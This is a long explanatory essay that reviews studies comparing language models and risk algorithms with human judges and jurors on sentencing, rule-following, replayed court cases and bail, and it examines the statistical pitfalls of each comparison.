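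In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions in total, to compare three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Each experiment used short stories in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result. The models again followed rules more rigidly than people did, and their decisions varied far less. So the rigidity that Posner and Saran found is not limited to their two cases. But short stories are unlike the long, untidy files on which judges spend most of their time.

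### Sentences close to the judges' average

Experimenters can rarely designate a correct sentence for a crime, as they can a correct choice between two states' laws. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers at the University of Haifa gave two fictional criminal cases, one involving rape and the other violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude models. They tried several kinds of instructions, including some with worked examples and some asking for step-by-step reasoning. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'.

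The researchers measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, while acknowledging that nobody knows the correct one. Every model was closer to that average than the judges typically were. The researchers argue that a system that passes this minimal test is also closer to any plausible correct sentence, and that models can therefore sentence more accurately than judges.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure favours any system whose sentences vary little. Suppose the judges' sentences average 60 months with a standard deviation of 20, so their average squared distance from 60 is 400. A machine that gives the same sentence every time, without reading the file, scores below 400 if that sentence is anywhere between 40 and 80 months. A clerk who knew the usual range for the offence could pick 70 months and score better than most of the judges.

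Being closer to the average also doesn't guarantee being closer to the right sentence. If the right sentence is 45 months, a machine that always gives 75 is off by 30 months.

| | Judges | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 60 | 75 |
| Average squared distance from the judges' average (60) | 400 | 225 |
| Average squared distance from the right sentence (45) | 625 | 900 |

The model is more consistent than the judges, which is what the researchers measured. But it does worse on the more important measure, accuracy, because it leans further than the judges in the direction in which they were already wrong.

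The argument holds if the model's sentence equals the judges' average, because the model then has their bias without their noise. The argument weakens as the model's sentence moves away from that average. Testers should therefore report how far, and in which direction, a model's average sentence differs from the judges' average, separately from how much its sentences vary.

The comparison with single judges also favours the model, because averaging several judges' sentences would reduce noise too. In the example, the average of four judges' sentences would have a standard deviation of 10 months instead of 20, so a court could halve the spread by having four judges sentence each offender independently and averaging the results. A model would provide the same benefit much more cheaply, but its lower cost and greater consistency don't show that it understands the offence better than a judge.

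The study covered only two crimes, so it also can't establish whether the models distinguish properly between offenders. Low variation in sentences is desirable only when the cases are alike. A useful follow-up would give the judges and the models 50 files of varying seriousness, then check whether the models' sentences rise and fall with the judges' average for each file.

### Mock jurors and inherited biases

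A more consistent system can also be swayed more consistently by an unfair influence. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) tested this by repeating an experiment that Bailey Fraser and colleagues ran on human mock jurors in 2023. The human jurors were 752 university students, according to *Can AI Jurors Perform Better than Humans?* The students read an eight-page trial transcript about an alleged sexual assault. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the delay before the allegation was reported (five, 20 or 35 years).

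Sun and colleagues gave each version 32 times to each of three models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, producing 2,304 responses. The models' average estimate of the probability of guilt was 64%, compared with 59% for the students. Yet the models returned guilty verdicts only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for the students. The models evidently needed a higher probability of guilt to convict. That may be closer to what criminal courts tell jurors to do, but the transcript had no correct verdict, so there was no way to check either group's accuracy.

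Each model's probabilities varied much less than the students', with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points compared with 22 to 32. But the models differed so much from one another that a defendant's chances of conviction would have depended on which company's model the court used. Sun and colleagues' regression figures imply that Claude almost never found the defendant guilty, whereas the two OpenAI models did so in roughly 30% of their responses.

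The students had been harsher on White defendants and on defendants with several accusers, and the models reproduced both effects. The odds that they would convict were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant, which would raise a 30% chance of conviction to about 40%. With five accusers instead of one, the odds were 18 times as high, which would raise a 3% chance to about 36%. The models also convicted dentists slightly more often than landscapers, and convicted more often when the accuser had reported the assault sooner. Neither factor had a robust effect on the students.

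Some of these influences are more suspect than others. Similar accusations made independently by five people may be real evidence, although many legal systems restrict the use of such evidence because jurors can give it too much weight. A long delay can weaken a memory. There is no similar justification for the influence of race. Sun and colleagues found that the models rated the White defendant as a more typical sex offender and as less credible, and that these ratings accounted for part of the difference.

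The models answered the questions behind those ratings before giving their verdicts, and one question was whether they worried about appearing racist. Such questions could have influenced the verdicts. However, the models were also harsher on White defendants in an earlier pilot without those questions, though less so than the students had been.

Sun and colleagues also showed the models two transcripts side by side, differing in one detail, and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. In this test, neither OpenAI model showed a bias against White defendants, and o1 rated the dentist *less* likely to be guilty. Claude mostly refused to choose. A model can thus appear neutral about race when the comparison is obvious and still treat defendants differently by race when it sees them one at a time, as a court would. Newer models may do better, but *LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports that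 neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on its fairness in judicial decisions.

### Whether departing from the rule is a mistake

The car accident experiment reflects badly on the judges only if they should have followed the designated law. Formalists think judges should apply the legal rule even when they dislike the result. Legal realists argue that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from a rule for moral or policy reasons. Posner and Saran treat GPT-5's perfect score as proof that the model is formalist, but leave open whether that makes it a better judge.

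Realists argue that judges should sometimes bend a rule to prevent absurd or cruel results, since lawmakers can't foresee every dispute. Posner and Saran think this helps the law develop and maintains public confidence. Many of the judges avoided the cap on damages in 2017 and 2018, for example, and the Kansas Supreme Court then held that it violated the right to a jury trial. If GPT-5 had replaced all the judges, it would have applied the cap whenever the designated law required it, without expressing reservations.

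Posner adds an argument from the war crimes experiment, in which GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students'. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his 2026 lecture, as the University of Chicago Law School reports. If experienced judges are better than students, and the model decides like a student, the model is probably worse than they are. But experience might improve some parts of judging and harm others. A judge of 20 years may be much better than a student at assessing a witness or managing a trial, but also more willing to let a defendant's personality affect a question of law.

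Formalists can reply that people plan their affairs around rules, and that a losing party can't challenge a reason she never sees. A legislature may also have had a purpose that is easy to miss in one sympathetic case. Supporters of caps, for instance, argue that juries tend to award too much when an injury is hard to value. The judges' opinions strengthen the formalist reply. In the war crimes case, none of them mentioned the defendant's character. In the car accident case, two Wyoming judges openly invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap, and an appeal court could review that reasoning. But none of the 17 judges who wrongly avoided the cap in the South Dakota versions mentioned such an exception. Either they were using discretion to do justice and hid it behind other reasons, or most of them simply used the wrong date to decide where people live.

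The designated answer in the South Dakota versions is doubtful. Under the standard, judges consider where the injury and the careless conduct happened, where the parties live and where their relationship is centred. The official commentary describes the state where both parties live as "likely" to have the closest connection when the issue is damages. Two South Dakota Supreme Court decisions applied the law of the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann infer that the flexible standard has in practice become a fixed rule. Posner and Saran disagree because the same materials allow exceptions and a judge could reasonably distinguish the two decisions. One judge chose Kansas law because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there.

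How badly the judges did depends heavily on who is right about this.

| What counts as an error | Judges' score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Any departure from the designated law | 52% (32 of 61) | 100% |
| Departures in Wyoming, plus South Dakota departures that used the wrong date for where the parties lived | 72% (44 of 61) | 100% |
| Departures in Wyoming only | 95% (58 of 61) | 100% |

The middle row is the fairest of the three. Because a South Dakota court could go either way, it counts either result as correct there, unless the judge reached it through a plain mistake. Some of those judges might have reached the same result without the mistake, so 72% may still slightly understate how well the judges did. GPT-5 does better than the judges in every row, but the gap in the last row comes from only three judges. All three were given Wyoming versions of the case, and two of them relied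 on the public policy exception.

If both answers were acceptable in South Dakota, GPT-5's 100 identical choices there show consistency rather than accuracy. Consistency is valuable because two passengers with the same injuries would receive the same compensation, but it also means that nobody would ever try the other reading. Posner accepts that some cases are close enough to be a coin toss, but wants a human to decide them "so we can argue about it".

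Posner and Saran's failed attempts with GPT-4o suggest that it is difficult to make a model use discretion by instructing it to. Katz and Zamir found a different problem. The models they tested largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide according to justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

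Suppose a freelancer's contract said she would lose her whole £7,000 fee if she delivered a staff handbook even a day late, and she missed the deadline by a day. Some human judges might enforce the clause, while others might look for a legal ground to relieve her of it. An automated judge told to apply the law would probably enforce such clauses against every freelancer, while one told to be fair might ignore clauses that both sides had freely agreed to. Whoever wrote the instructions would be deciding a question that judges now decide case by case.

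## Tests on cases that courts have already decided

Experiments with newly written cases cover one or two disputes each, but court archives contain millions of real ones. A tester can give a model the file of an old case without the outcome, ask who should win, and compare the answer with the court's. The court's decision is the reference standard, and the model's score is the share of cases in which it agrees with the court. These tests are inexpensive and can cover many kinds of dispute.

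A score has to be compared with a baseline, however. If a court rejects 80% of appeals, a program that rejects every appeal without reading it will score 80%. It also matters whether the tester asks the model to decide the case or to predict what the court did, because a good prediction may depend on things that should never influence a decision, such as which judge had the case.

### The US Supreme Court

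In June 2024, Unikowsky, who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, the briefs in every case the Court had fully decided that term. Claude reached the same result as the Court in 27 of 37 cases, or 73%. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes him calling the results "otherworldly" and saying that he often found Claude more persuasive than the Court in the ten cases where they disagreed.

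The score is less impressive because the Court reverses most of the cases it hears. It tends to choose cases in which it suspects a mistake. A program that always answered "reverse" would also have scored 73% in the following term. Unikowsky's view of the ten disagreements is weak evidence too, because he knew which reasoning came from the machine.

Unikowsky's later trials tested other skills. Hasday reports that Claude proposed legal standards that neither side had suggested, and that Unikowsky thought at least one was clearer than anything from the parties or the Court. Justice Elena Kagan said Claude had done "an exceptional job" on a difficult question about the right to confront witnesses, according to Above the Law. In 2025, Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that the justices had asked him in a real hearing. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports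 that many of its answers sounded plausible, though it sometimes missed the point of a question. By April 2026, the work was so well known that Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky in court whether Claude should decide his case, and Unikowsky said no, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito*.

Stiglitz (2026) ran a more systematic test in *The Predictable Court*. He trained a model on the Court's cases from the 2010 to 2023 terms, then had it predict the decisions of the 2024 term from the lower court's decision, the briefs and the hearing transcript in each case. The human forecasts came from a website where people compete to predict the Court's decisions.

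| | Model | Always "reverse" | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of 56 cases | 82% | 73% | 76% |
| Votes of individual justices | 74% | 65% | about 80% |

The model got 46 cases right, five more than the "reverse" program. Because the test included so few cases, the model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The model also recognised only seven of the 15 cases in which the Court upheld the lower court. Special training may not be necessary, because general-purpose models scored between 76% and 82% on the 2023 term in a 2026 study by Amit Haim and colleagues, which Stiglitz cites.

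These good forecasts aren't evidence of good judging, because they can depend on patterns that a judge couldn't properly use to decide a case. Stiglitz's model learned, for example, that Justice Clarence Thomas tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticises the side defending the lower court's ruling.

### Facts written after the result

Many replays take the facts from the published judgment, because researchers can rarely get the original file. The judgment's author already knew who had won. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues measured how much this helps a model. They collected 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals and tested models on 1,128 of them. Each model received a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted a win, a loss or some other outcome.

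The researchers scored predictions with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each of the three outcomes, it combines the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of cases with that outcome that the model identified. It then averages the three scores, so a model can't score well by predicting only the most common outcome.

| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model | 0.62 |
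| Same type of model, retrained without 200 giveaway phrases | 0.62 |
| Model using only the 200 giveaway phrases | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek, a language model, with five worked examples | 0.54 |
| Employment law PhD students | about 0.51 |
| DeepSeek without examples | 0.47 |
| Always "loss" (calculated from the mix of outcomes in the whole collection) | about 0.22 |

The summaries were supposed to leave out the result, but phrases such as "claimant failed to" remained. A model given only such phrases did better than the human experts. Watson and colleagues find it reassuring that the model performed almost as well when they removed the phrases and retrained it.

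This reassurance is limited, because the list of phrases was rough. DeepSeek compiled it, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with its classification only 53% of the time. One supposed giveaway, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. Removing phrases also doesn't change the judge's choice of facts. A judge who believed the freelancer might write that she delivered the handbook in March, even though her word was the only evidence in the file.

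The comparison with the PhD students doesn't show that the models were better at deciding claims, either. The summaries averaged about 80 tokens, or perhaps 60 words, and no tribunal would decide a claim on so little information.

A better test would use only documents that existed before the decision. Watson and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Masha Medvedeva and colleagues that did this for the European Court of Human Rights, and the models' scores fell. Some of the fall may have occurred because early documents can lack information that the court received later.

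### Matching the appeal court

Hasday proposes measuring the accuracy of the machine and of human judges by how often their decisions match the higher court's. He limits the test to decisions made on written material, because appeal judges can't check a trial judge's impression of a witness. He would also exclude cases in which the higher court overrules a precedent that the lower court had to follow.

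A tester might compare a model with human judges by running it on every old case that went to appeal. This would be unfair to the judges, because losing parties are more likely to appeal when the judge was wrong. Suppose trial judges decide 1,000 motions and get 120 wrong. The losers appeal half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, and the appeal court always gets the answer right. Suppose also that the model would get 12% of the motions wrong, but that its mistakes are unrelated to the judges' mistakes. Of the 104 appealed decisions, the judges got 60 wrong, while the model would get about 12 wrong.

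| | Judges correct | Machine correct |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 decisions | 880 (88%) | 880 (88%) |
| The 104 appealed decisions | 44 (42%) | about 92 (88%) |

The machine is no more accurate than the judges, but it matches the appeal court twice as often. Tossing a coin would also match the appeal court more often than the judges do, in about 52 of the 104 cases.

Appeals can also favour the judges, because when an appeal court defers to a trial judge, a machine that decided differently is marked wrong. New evidence complicates the comparison too, since a reversal based on it doesn't mean that the first judge misread the file. *AppellateGen* (2026), a collection of 7,351 Chinese judgments paired with the results of their appeals, labels facts that first came up on appeal.

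Hasday's own version avoids the unfair comparison by assigning new cases at random to the machine or to human judges, so that each faces appeals against its own decisions. He would count both how often losers appeal and how often the higher court agrees with the original decision. The two measures can conflict if people distrust the machine. Suppose the machine and the judges each decide 1,000 motions and get 120 wrong. Losers appeal half of the wrong decisions in both groups, but they appeal 15% of the machine's correct decisions and only 5% of the judges'. The appeal court would then reverse 60 of the 192 machine decisions it reviewed, or 31%, and 60 of the 104 human ones, or 58%. The machine would have a lower reversal rate but a higher appeal rate, although it was as accurate as the judges.

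Hasday also suggests a better test, in which a higher court reviews a random sample of decisions whether or not anyone appeals. His example is the US Board of Immigration Appeals, where 23 judges mostly decide alone on the written record. Losing parties take about a quarter of the board's decisions to a federal appeal court. One such court said in 2005 that it had reversed the board, at least partly, in 40% of cases over the previous year, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the unappealed decisions were wrong. Hasday would promote some of the board's judges to a new reviewing court and put machines in their old posts. The new court would check random decisions by the machines and the remaining judges. In the invented example, such a sample would correctly show 88% for both the judges and the machine.

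A court could apply the same idea to old cases by having appeal judges decide a random sample afresh. That would cost more than using existing appeals, but without it a tester has to guess whether the cases nobody appealed were decided correctly. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (2025) raises this problem for the European Court of Human Rights, where a panel of seven judges hears most cases and only some go on to the 17-judge Grand Chamber. The study treats the Grand Chamber's decisions as correct, which leaves open whether the panel was right in the cases that went no further.

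### Cases the model has already read

Because court decisions are public, contamination is a greater risk in replays than in experiments with newly written cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) checked for it with 406 questions based on American judgments. For each question, the model had to pick from six options the legal point that a cited case had established. Given only the citation, without the passage discussing the case, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74% of the time. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

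A model that can recall a case doesn't necessarily rely on that memory. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, another recent model, scored 73.8% with the original passages and 73.3% after the researchers replaced the names and citations with invented ones. But these passages contained strong clues to the answer. Memory might help much more when a model decides a close dispute again from a file that doesn't reveal who won.

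Changing the names may not disguise a case with unusual facts. A safer method is to use cases decided after the model's training ended and to block web searches during the test. Unikowsky's trial partly met this condition, since it used Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024 and can't have learned from later decisions. Stiglitz also tested his model on a later term than those he trained it on, but he used other language models to extract the legal issues from the briefs. If any of those had trained on text from after the decisions, their extracts could have contained hints about the results.

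### Disputes that never reach judgment

Most disputes settle, and those that don't differ from the rest. Suppose the freelancer is claiming £7,000 and a trial would cost each side £1,000. If both sides think she has an 80% chance of winning, she expects to end up with £4,600 from a trial, and the business expects to lose £6,600. Both would do better to settle for any amount in between. But if the business thinks her chance is only 30%, it will pay no more than £3,100, which is less than she expects from a trial, so they can't agree.

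Such disagreements are more likely when a case is uncertain. In 1984, George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that each side's chance of winning should therefore tend towards 50% in cases that reach judgment. Stiglitz found some support for this, since most of his model's estimates put the chance of reversal at a little over 50%. But the Supreme Court also chooses which cases it hears, which could also explain the pattern.

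A replay may therefore understate how well a model would handle the full range of disputes, including those with an obvious answer. It could also miss problems that occur mainly in ordinary cases. As Posner and Saran note, most cases end without a published opinion, and a typical small claim leaves little for researchers to study. Introducing an automated judge would also change which disputes get decided. If a decision cost £20 and took a week, people who now settle might prefer one.

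### When agreement rewards mistakes

Like other tests that score a machine by how well it matches human judges, a replay of decided cases rewards the machine for sharing their mistakes. Suppose a court gets 12 of 100 two-sided cases wrong. A machine that decides all 100 correctly will agree with the court in 88. A machine that repeats six of the court's mistakes and decides every other case correctly will agree with the court in 94, because the six shared mistakes also count as matches. The replay will therefore rank it above the perfect machine.

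Testers should therefore examine the disagreements as well as count them. *An AI Justice at the Wisconsin Supreme Court* (2025), published on the website SCOWstats, used Google's NotebookLM to assess briefs filed with the court. Public defenders won one of their six cases, but NotebookLM rated their briefs more persuasive in all six. The court may have been too harsh on defendants, or the software may have been too easily persuaded by their lawyers. The agreement rate doesn't show which explanation is correct.

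When a model and a court disagree, the quality of the model's reasoning doesn't show which is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) examined 30 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and found that better reasoning had almost no connection with matching the court's result. An independent panel could decide the disputed cases without knowing which answer was the court's. But if the panel saw only those cases, it would miss every mistake that the court and the model shared.

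### Whether the answer stays the same

A model's score on past cases also depends on how consistently it answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), using 500 US federal appeals in which one of the three judges had dissented. They used a language model to summarize each case in five paragraphs, with invented names and the best arguments for each side. They asked each of three models every question 20 times at a temperature of zero.

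| Model | Questions on which the answer changed at least once | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column makes the models look more erratic than they were on a typical pair of runs. A model that gave the same answer 95% of the time would still give a different answer at least once in 20 runs on 64% of questions. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers found that the models had weighed the arguments differently, but found no unsound analysis.

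All three models agreed with the courts about half the time. That isn't surprising for cases on which the judges had disagreed, especially as the judges had the full record and the models had only summaries. But the models agreed with one another in 70% to 79% of runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training led the models to similar answers.

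These models are now old, but tests show that newer ones still sometimes change their answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) asked models about ten contracts, and repeat answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash disagreed in 6 of 90 comparisons under one set-up and 9 of 90 under another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had the model Luna check written answers against marking criteria twice, and its two verdicts differed on 11 of 82 items. Neither test measured how often a current model changes its decision on a complete court file.

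Researchers have also tested models by changing the wording of the instructions. Posner and Saran cite experiments by the law professor Jonathan Choi, which found that models were highly sensitive to phrasing and often disagreed with one another. They also cite a finding by Brandon Waldon and colleagues that slight rewordings of a legal question produced markedly different answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports a test in which two older small models compared pairs of answers to general questions. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

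Lowering the temperature can hide this problem. Suppose that at a temperature of one, a model has a 60% chance of allowing a claim under one wording and a 40% chance under another. Two runs with the same wording then disagree 48% of the time. Near zero, the model always allows the claim under the first wording and always dismisses it under the second, so repeat runs agree but the result depends entirely on the wording.

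Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, observed a similar effect when models chose the better of two answers. At a temperature of one, Qwen3.6-27B made different choices on two identical requests 35% of the time. At zero, it did so less than 1% of the time, but the measured effect of wording was almost five times as large. A tester who only repeated the same request would have concluded that the model had become far more reliable.

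Changes between runs can help identify close cases. When *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, a model that gives a probability for each verdict, its verdicts changed only in cases where its average probability was between 40% and 60%. A court could send such cases to a human judge. That wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes on every run, and *Same Scores, Different Decisions* found that some answers that stayed the same between runs were wrong.

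## Bail decisions, where the outcome can be checked

In most legal disputes, no later event reveals whether the judge was right, but bail is a partial exception. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must stay in jail, often by setting an amount the defendant must pay first. The decision depends largely on how likely the defendant is to flee or commit a new crime. If the judge releases the defendant, court and police records later show, in part, whether the defendant did either.

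American judges make millions of bail decisions each year, so researchers have plenty of data. In the cities studied most closely, judges must by law consider only the defendant's risk, which helps explain why bail comes closest to passing Hasday's three-step test. Busy courts also assign cases more or less at random, which makes judges easier to compare. Most of the algorithms in these studies are risk scores or other prediction programs, but one study also tested a language model.

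### Selective labels

The bail decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so researchers can't tell from the data whether jail was necessary. This is called the selective labels problem. If judges relied only on defendants' records, researchers could largely solve it by comparing jailed defendants with released ones who have similar records, but judges also respond to what they see in court.

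Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge releases the 60 who have a relative in court promising to bring them back, and jails the other 40. The data don't include the relatives.

| Defendants | Number | Decision | Would miss court if released | Recorded as missing court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative in court | 60 | Release | 6 | 6 |
| No relative in court | 40 | Jail | 20 | Unknown |

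An algorithm trained on these records learns that 10% of such defendants miss court, so it recommends releasing all 100. A researcher who applies the same 10% to the jailed group expects only four more missed hearings, when there would be 20. The judge looks needlessly harsh because the data omit something the judge knew. The records would look the same if the judge had jailed the 40 for an irrelevant reason, such as their clothes, and in that case the estimate of four might be correct.

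The problem affects only some disagreements. D'Amour encountered it at a company that made small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025). If a program would have refused a loan that a human officer had approved, the repayment records showed which was right, but if it would have approved a loan the officer had refused, there was no repayment to record. Similarly, a researcher can check an algorithm's advice to jail someone a judge released, but not its advice to release someone a judge jailed.

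### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) partly solved the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used the records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court from facts such as age, current charge and criminal record. It combined many decision trees, built in sequence so that each corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

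The researchers then took advantage of differences between judges. In the invented example below, lenient and strict judges each receive 1,000 randomly assigned defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 150 |
| Strict judges | 800 | 125 |
| Lenient judges, then the algorithm jails 100 more | 800 | 100 |

The algorithm starts with the 900 people whom the lenient judges released and picks the 100 riskiest for jail. All 900 have a recorded outcome, so nobody has to guess what they would have done. Jailing 100 more people prevents 25 missed hearings when strict judges choose them and 50 when the algorithm does. But the lenient judges had already chosen the first 100 to jail, perhaps using things they saw in court. The example shows that lenient judges and an algorithm together can outperform strict judges, but not that the algorithm could work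 alone.

To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about the defendants whom even lenient judges jailed. Their simulations suggested that the algorithm could reduce crime (here, mainly failure to appear in court) by 14.4% to 24.7% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The lowest figures come from the most pessimistic assumption about the jailed defendants.

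The potential gains are large because the judges often ranked defendants badly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those at 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from across the risk range rather than mainly the riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offenses and treating low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious.

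A model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges did. It presumably applied their usual approach consistently from case to case, which suggests that some of their mistakes came from inconsistency. In simulations, the main algorithm could achieve its gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what judges want to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is the minimum his method could establish, so the true share may be higher. Using an algorithm only where judges made systematic mistakes produced better results than leaving every decision to them. When the algorithm made every decision, whether the results improved depended on how one weighed jailing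 people against the risks of releasing them.

### Judges who override a score

In many courts, judges already receive an algorithm's advice and can reject it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's risk tool added up points for facts such as the number of pending charges, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

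Some judges override the tool because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate that preference from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring people had been kept in jail, so the researchers estimated how they would have behaved from the pattern across judges. Suppose one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants, and 14% of those released miss court or face a new arrest. For a second judge the figures are 90% and 16%, and for a third they are 95% and 17%. Extending this trend gives an estimate that 18% would miss court or face a new arrest if all were released. This method is reasonable because cases were randomly assigned to judges.

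By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. On average, the overrides increased misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have reduced misconduct by choosing at random whom to release against the algorithm's advice and whom to detain.

These results depend on extending the line correctly. If the analysis doesn't use the random assignment of judges or make any assumption about jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in several different ways. Their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10%, so a court couldn't simply use them to decide which judges should be free to override the tool.

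The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar records, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race.

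Much of this extra information was on paper. The judges usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. A language model could read an officer's note about mental illness, but the study doesn't show whether it would use such notes as well as the best judges did.

### The Dane County trial

In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave the judge a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The judge could order cash bail or a signature bond, which lets a defendant leave without paying. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases.

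They counted two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have avoided rearrest on a signature bond, and granting a signature bond to someone who was then rearrested. The first kind can't be observed in any particular case, but random assignment still allows a comparison, as the invented figures below show.

| Outcome per 1,000 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
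| Signature bond, no new arrest | 600 | 610 |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge ordered needless cash bail for N − 600 people without the score and N − 610 with it. The score therefore prevented 10 needless bail orders, whatever N is, and 20 errors of the other kind. We can calculate from the trial how many fewer errors the judge made with the score, but not the total number made with or without it.

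In the real data, the score made no significant difference to either kind of error, though it did influence some decisions. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% after seeing it.

### Estimating how the score would do alone

No group in the trial had bail decided by the score alone, but the researchers could work out what the score would have recommended in every case. In the 943 cases in which the judge didn't see the score, the judge's decision differed from that recommendation 284 times. In 195 of those, the judge chose a signature bond and the score would have recommended cash bail, so the outcome under a signature bond is known. In the other 89, the judge ordered cash bail and the score would have recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows what would have happened under one.

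Suppose the police rearrested 60 of the 195. The score would have been right about those 60, but following it would have meant needless cash bail for the other 135. The result for the 89 could be anywhere between two extremes.

| Score's errors minus the judge's errors | If none of the 89 would have been arrested again | If all 89 would have been |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | +46 | +135 |
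| Signature bond followed by a new arrest | −60 | +29 |
| All errors | −14 | +164 |

In this example, the score would certainly order more needless cash bail than the judge, but it might make slightly fewer errors in total. The trial's results followed a similar pattern, although they came from a more elaborate method that combined both halves of the trial. On its own, the score would have ordered substantially more needless cash bail than the judge, with no clear difference in the other kind of error. Its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants, but not for defendants as a whole.

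Whether the judge was better therefore depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose one needless bail order is c times as bad as one signature bond followed by a new arrest. In the example, the score's disadvantage is at least 46c − 60, which is positive when c exceeds about 1.3. With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. After allowing for chance, they found the judge preferable when c was at least 1.78. Below that, the results were inconclusive, so the score was never clearly better.

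In a longer draft of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) also found the judge preferable for missed hearings if c was at least 1.63. For new violent crime, which was rare, the judge was preferable even if a needless bail order was only 0.35 times as bad as the other error.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. It would have ordered more needless cash bail than the judge in every group they examined. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 was already old when the final paper appeared in September 2025. Llama 3 also had little chance to do well in this test. The researchers gave it 12 facts about each defendant instead of a case file, and asked for its decision before its explanation. They also told it to order cash bail if the risks were "too high", without explaining how high that was.

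### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to contradict each other partly because they asked different questions.

| Study | Algorithm | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Machine learning trained on New York cases | Algorithm alone against judges, with the same share of defendants in jail | Algorithm better |
| Angelova and colleagues | Points-based score developed in the city | Score alone against judges who saw it, at each judge's release rate | Score better than 90% of judges |
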